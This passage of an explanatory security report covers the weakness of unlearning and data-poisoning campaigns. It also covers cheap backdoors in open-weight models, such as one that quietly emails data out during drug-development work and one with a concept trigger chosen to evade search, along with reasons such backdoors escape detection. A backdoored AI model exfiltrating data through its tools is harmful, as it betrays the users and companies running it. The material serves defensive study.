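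*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) measured how little fine-tuning it takes to restore removed knowledge. The researchers used their own method and two older ones to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from a model with 7 billion weights. After 200 fine-tuning steps with eight examples each, the model had regained nearly all its performance on a test of that knowledge. Their method held up better than the older two when the fine-tuning text was Wikipedia articles, but not when it was harmless biology papers.

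A customer could therefore undo unlearning by accident. The benchmark *BLUR* (2025) reports that training on general-purpose data restored some biology knowledge that developers had removed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that models could recover forgotten content after training on harmless text that didn't contain it, and points to similar sentence structure as a cause.

A method can do well on ordinary tests and still have this weakness. The method in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and remaining usefulness when removing 1 percent of a set of facts about fictional authors, well ahead of seven alternatives. Its performance still fell when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the forgotten text. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared its method with a model retrained without the text, which is the right comparison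 because any model can learn a text from scratch. The forgotten knowledge came back more slowly than with older methods, but still faster than the retrained model learned it.

Most of these experiments measured answers to questions, so they are only indirect evidence about exact passages or phone numbers. The Gauss-Newton team found that the weight change that produced the forgetting could be applied again after fine-tuning with little effort. A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself could do this, but someone who has downloaded the model has no reason to.

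### Which defences reach the memorised text?

Of these five defences, only output filters leave the weights unchanged. Refusal training changes the weights but mostly hides the memorised text rather than removing it, and the same seems true of most unlearning. Deduplication and differential privacy reduce how much the model memorises during training. For the support company, the easiest measure is to search the archive for phone numbers and replace them with a placeholder before fine-tuning, so that the model can't memorise them from the archive unless the search misses some. This doesn't work for text that a model needs to learn from.

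| Defence | Effect on the weights | Accidental leakage | Prompted extraction | Extraction after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Change them but mostly cover the text | Little help, since nobody has asked for the text | Make the attacker try more often | Weak, because fine-tuning can undo them |
| Output filters | None; they cover the text | Good for listed text | Good for listed text, but can miss altered copies | Still work on the provider's service, but not on downloaded weights |
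| Deduplication | Less repeated text memorised | About ten times less copying in one experiment | Reduces it, though combined attacks recover more | Should leave less to expose |
| Differential privacy | Limits what any one record adds | Strong for rare text | Strong for rare text, with no useful guarantee for text repeated many times | The same guarantee holds |
| Unlearning | Changes them but often only covers the text | Helps with text the developer has identified | Partial, since some prompts still recover it | Weak in most tests, unless the provider repeats the unlearning |

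## Have these attacks been used outside research?

People outside research have tried to poison language models, but there is no well-documented case of poisoned training data changing a widely used model. Security specialists have shown that tampering with a downloadable model takes few resources. The confirmed harm comes from related attacks, such as malware hidden in model files and false claims planted where a chatbot's live search will find them. Extracting memorised text has mattered mostly in court, where rights holders have used the text as evidence.

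### Sabotage by website owners

In January 2026, opponents of AI launched Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to feed corrupted text to the crawlers that collect training data. Its stated aim, quoted in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026), is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Owners can hide links from the project in their pages, and these lead to a nearly endless supply of bad data. An unnamed member told the technology news site *The Register* that the data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. This person is also the only source for the claim that the members work for large US AI companies.

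Docs.rs' *miasma 0.1.14* documents a free program that serves Poison Fountain's data to crawlers, on pages that keep linking to more of it. This is evidence that people want to take part in the project, but it doesn't show that any developer trained on the data. Landymore wrote in January that it was not yet clear how many sites would join or how easily AI companies could filter the data out. Since then, nobody appears to have published evidence that the data affected a model.

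The effect is probably small. Buggy code without a trigger is meant to make a model worse in general, and that kind of damage depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned, so the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor doesn't apply here. Poisoning even 0.1 percent of a training mix the size of Olmo 3's would take 5.9 billion tokens, or nearly 6 million pages of 1,000 tokens each that get past the filters.

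If the project did work, outsiders could hardly tell, because all models sometimes make programming mistakes. A provider could check by training one model with the suspect pages and another without them, then comparing how often each writes faulty code.

AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a looser campaign by r/poison, a Reddit group that gained 46,000 followers between January and August. Members write false stories in the style of personal experience, which AI companies value. False posts of this kind once led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The error probably didn't come from training, because search summaries draw on pages fetched when a user asks a question.

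### Did the Pravda network get into training data?

The best-known case of suspected state-backed poisoning, the Pravda network, is uncertain in the same way. The network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. Few people visit the sites, so researchers suspect they are aimed at search engines and AI crawlers. Some call this tactic "LLM grooming".

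In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time, and several cited Pravda articles as sources. Those citations suggest live search, because a chatbot that links to a specific article has usually just retrieved it. A model's weights don't record which page a claim came from.

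Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that four chatbots repeated the disinformation in only 5 percent of their answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8 percent. The references mostly appeared in answers to narrow questions that more reliable outlets had hardly covered, so the researchers blamed gaps in the available information rather than successful manipulation of the models. The two tests used different questions, so the difference between a third and 5 percent is weak evidence that the problem shrank.

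Neither result shows that the network's text reached a model through training. A better test would be to ask the same questions with search switched off and include claims first published after the model's training cutoff. The model can't have learned those claims in training, so if it repeated them as often as the older ones, the questions themselves were probably suggesting the answers. If it repeated only the older claims, training would be a more likely explanation, although the model could have learned them from other sites that carried the same stories. Some Pravda pages may well be in training sets, since crawlers collect billions of public pages, but only the developers can check whether those pages passed the filters.

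### Poisoning a downloadable model for less than $100

Demonstrations on open-weight models, which anyone can download, are much better documented than attempts on the web. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear described one such demonstration on X. She is a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and also works for the security company Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that the demonstration cost under $100 and took about an hour.

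The fullest published summary of Paxton-Fear's work is by Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта*, an article on a Russian security site that links to her thread. Paxton-Fear began with a harmless test of whether further training could change a model's coding style. The model picked up the new style quickly and kept to it even when told to go back to the old one. She then used ten training examples to make a model regularly write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands on the machine. The behaviour persisted with new prompts and in subject areas the examples hadn't covered.

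Ten examples is in line with earlier experiments in which the attacker controlled the whole fine-tuning dataset. Antipov also reports that larger models were easier to change. Bowen and colleagues found the same general trend, but it was not significant in their tests of a backdoor that produced insecure code. Antipov's summary does not include the base model, success rate or trigger. If the flaw appeared in ordinary answers, this was poisoning without a backdoor, and a company that reviewed the code the model wrote would have a fair chance of noticing the flaw.

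David Kaplan, who leads AI security at Origin, built a model that, according to Antipov, behaved normally until it worked on drug development, when it quietly sent data out through its email tool. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that running a model locally doesn't rule out this kind of leak. Many Western companies run Chinese open-weight models on their own computers so that their data doesn't travel to a provider they distrust. This addresses only the network threat, because a backdoored model running locally as an agent can still use its tools to send the data out.

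The security company AISLE put the same backdoor into five open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports that training each one took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor. The trigger was a concept that the model had to recognise from many small cues. This was harder to train than a fixed string because the model could learn the wrong cue, but it left defenders no phrase to search for. Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

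These demonstrations show that one person can make a harmful model cheaply, but not that anyone would install it. The specialists chose, trained and ran the model themselves, so they didn't have to persuade a worthwhile target to download an unfamiliar version, which would probably be the hardest step for a criminal.

### Malicious files and poisoned weights

Public repositories contain harmful uploads, but the confirmed ones mostly carry ordinary malware. These are easy to mistake for training-data attacks because "backdoor" has an older meaning in computer security, a hidden way into a machine. The word appears in the title of Anhaia's *Hugging Face Pulled Dozens of Backdoored Models. Here's the Pattern*. The article opens with a case from April 2026, in which a page on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, had a deceptively familiar name and served a conventional remote-control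 program. Attackers exploited a related software flaw less than ten hours after its disclosure. The attack did not depend on anything a model had learned.

Model files can carry malware because some older formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. An attacker can use that code to take control of the computer before the model generates any text. Newer formats such as safetensors prevent this by storing only the model's weights and some descriptive information. They don't protect against poisoned weights, because the attacker has changed the weights themselves.

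| | Malware in a model file | Poisoned weights |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | When the file is opened | When the model answers or uses a tool |
| What a scanner can look for | Program instructions | No recognisable code, only numbers |
| Effect of a numbers-only format | Removes the usual route | None |
| Known cases on public repositories | Hundreds | Demonstrations, with no confirmed attack on a widely used model |

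The estimate of hundreds comes from the security company JFrog. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites JFrog's finding that 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or fewer than one in 2,500, contained malicious code. The figure comes directly after a description of backdoors that lie dormant in weights, so readers could think JFrog found 400 of those backdoors, which a search for malicious code can't detect.

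The clearest statement on poisoned weights comes from Semgrep's July 2026 post *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain*, which acknowledges that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open-source model. Semgrep also argues in the post that the danger is serious and urgent, so it had a strong reason to cite a case if it knew of one. The statement does not cover obscure models, accidental contamination or anything discovered later that year.

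A backdoor would be easiest to place in an obscure model. Harabor, Ye and colleagues point out in *Ghost Hunt* that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names. The makers of these models have removed the internal direction behind refusals, so the models comply with almost any request. Individuals upload most of them, and some have had millions of downloads. Abliteration changes a model's weights, so a user who compares an abliterated model with the original will find differences whether or not someone has added a backdoor.

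### Memorised text in court

Criminals have little reason to extract most memorised text, because they can usually get it more easily elsewhere. Copyright owners have more reason to do so, because they have the original to compare with the output, know which company to sue, and may need only a few clear examples. People whose private details leak to a stranger usually never find out, so privacy cases are less likely to reach court.

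Four first-instance rulings from 2025 show how differently judges can treat the same technical fact.

| Case | Court and date | Treatment of memorised works |
|---|---|---|
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Federal court in California, June 2025 | Little memorisation of the authors' books shown; Meta won on training |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Federal court in California, June 2025 | Memorisation assumed for argument's sake; training was fair use |
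| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* | High Court in London, November 2025 | The model didn't store the images, so it was not an infringing copy |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | Munich Regional Court, November 2025 | Lyrics memorised in the weights were themselves unlawful copies |

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, based its case on nine songs. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics, so the court reasoned that the text must be fixed in the model, even if only as probabilities spread over many weights. It held that both the memorised lyrics and the chatbot's answers infringed copyright. Europe's exception for text and data mining didn't apply, because it covers copying for analysis and not the lasting storage of a work. The court also rejected the argument that users were responsible for the answers because they wrote the prompts, and held OpenAI responsible instead.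 The ruling was open to appeal.

The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, which generates images rather than text. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. It also dropped its claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts in question. That left the question of whether the weights were an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge decided that a copy must have contained the work at some point, and that these weights never had. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on that issue.

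The two European decisions conflict less than their headlines suggest. The Munich court had seen lyrics that matched the originals, while the London court ruled on a model that it found stored no copies. A British court might follow the London judge's reasoning and still reach a different answer if an open-weight model could recite most of a novel.

In California, the question was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Judge William Alsup accepted for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models had memorised the authors' books. He gave weight to the authors not alleging that any infringing text had reached users, and noted that Anthropic ran software between the model and its users to prevent this. He said the case would have been different if the outputs had been infringing. Anthropic lost on another point, its library of pirated books, and agreed in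 September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion. The payment settled claims about how the company got its copies, though it is sometimes taken as compensation for memorisation.

Meta won partly because an expert couldn't get its Llama models to produce more than about 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. Later results for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by the lead plaintiff, agree with this. J. K. Rowling, whose first Harry Potter novel Llama 3.1 70B had largely memorised, was not a plaintiff. Judge Vince Chhabria stressed that his decision covered only the thirteen authors before him, and suggested that others could win with better evidence of harm to the market for their books. The way researchers count a match could therefore affect the next case, as the dispute over book coverage in fine-tuned models illustrates.

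The two rulings also differ on the value of an output filter. A filter helped Anthropic because the American judge cared about what reached the public. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a filter would keep copied text out of the answers but leave an unlawful copy in the weights. A developer who wanted to satisfy both courts would have to reduce memorisation during training.

### What the lack of known incidents shows

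It is tempting to conclude from the missing cases that nobody poisons models. How far that follows depends on how likely an attack would be to come to light. Let p be the probability, before looking at any reports, that somebody has planted a working backdoor in a model that people use. Let d be the chance that investigators would by now have discovered and published it. If there are no reports, the probability becomes

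p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose p is 20 percent. If d were 90 percent, the lack of reports would cut the probability to about 2.4 percent. If d were 5 percent, the probability would fall only to 19.2 percent. These inputs are invented, but they show how much the argument depends on d.

d may be low, partly because a good backdoor stays inactive without its trigger. In the pretraining study that planted a hidden download command in agents, ordinary command requests set it off 0.0 percent of the time, according to *AI模型越大越容易被投毒* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Even when a backdoor acts, the victim may blame something else. If the support chatbot gave a few customers refunds they weren't owed, the company would probably suspect a badly written policy before one ticket in its archive. Stolen credentials look the same whether a backdoored agent sent them or an employee fell for a fake email.

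Investigators also have little to examine, because most commercial providers publish neither their training data nor their weights. A provider that found poisoned data in its own training set might prefer to retrain without disclosing it. Open-weight models can be examined, but Microsoft (2026) described its February research on detecting backdoors in them as groundwork for a practical scanner, so large-scale screening had barely begun.

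Semgrep argues that access to the weights hardly helps with detection, since nobody can yet work out from them everything a model will do. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that every known detection method needs some kind of access, and that outsiders have no such access to closed models. It cites Anthropic's probes, which almost perfectly separated triggered from ordinary behaviour in the company's own sleeper-agent models. It adds that a tampered copy of a model has a different cryptographic fingerprint from the official release, so users who check the fingerprint can avoid it.

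The reply is right that open weights give an auditor more to examine. But fingerprints have the same limit for models as for training data, and they don't help if the publisher planted the backdoor. The method behind the probes may not work well for repairing models either. Harabor and colleagues built a direction from the same questions Anthropic had used, and tried to use it to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. It worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. The study didn't test whether the probes could still detect the backdoors.

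The lack of reports is evidence against some kinds of attack. If a backdoor made a popular coding agent contact the same unknown server thousands of times, many companies' network logs would record it, and somebody would probably have noticed. A backdoor aimed at one firm, or one that its maker hasn't used yet, would leave almost no records.

### Why an attacker might choose something simpler

A more ordinary explanation for the lack of cases is that criminals have better options. Someone who poisons web pages has to wait months for a new model, can't tell whether the pages survived filtering, and may find that later training has weakened the effect. If they instead plant a false claim for a chatbot's search tool to find, they can check the result the same day. Malware in a model file gives an attacker control of the machine as soon as the victim opens the file, while a backdoored model has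 to be deployed, given useful tools and shown the trigger.

The known cases fit this explanation. Attackers have repeatedly put malware on model repositories, and the false claims that reached the public through chatbots seem to have come through search. Paxton-Fear's $100 test doesn't contradict the explanation, because that money covers making the model, not finding a victim. An attacker who has already persuaded a company to download a file will usually get more from conventional malware.

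That advantage depends on the defences staying as they are. Repositories scan for malicious code, and file formats that store only numbers remove the easiest place to hide it, so conventional malware should become harder to deliver this way. Agents are also getting access to email, files and command lines, which makes control of a model's behaviour more valuable. Poisoned weights would appeal most to a patient attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, such as an intelligence service. Such an attacker's successes are also the least likely to become public.
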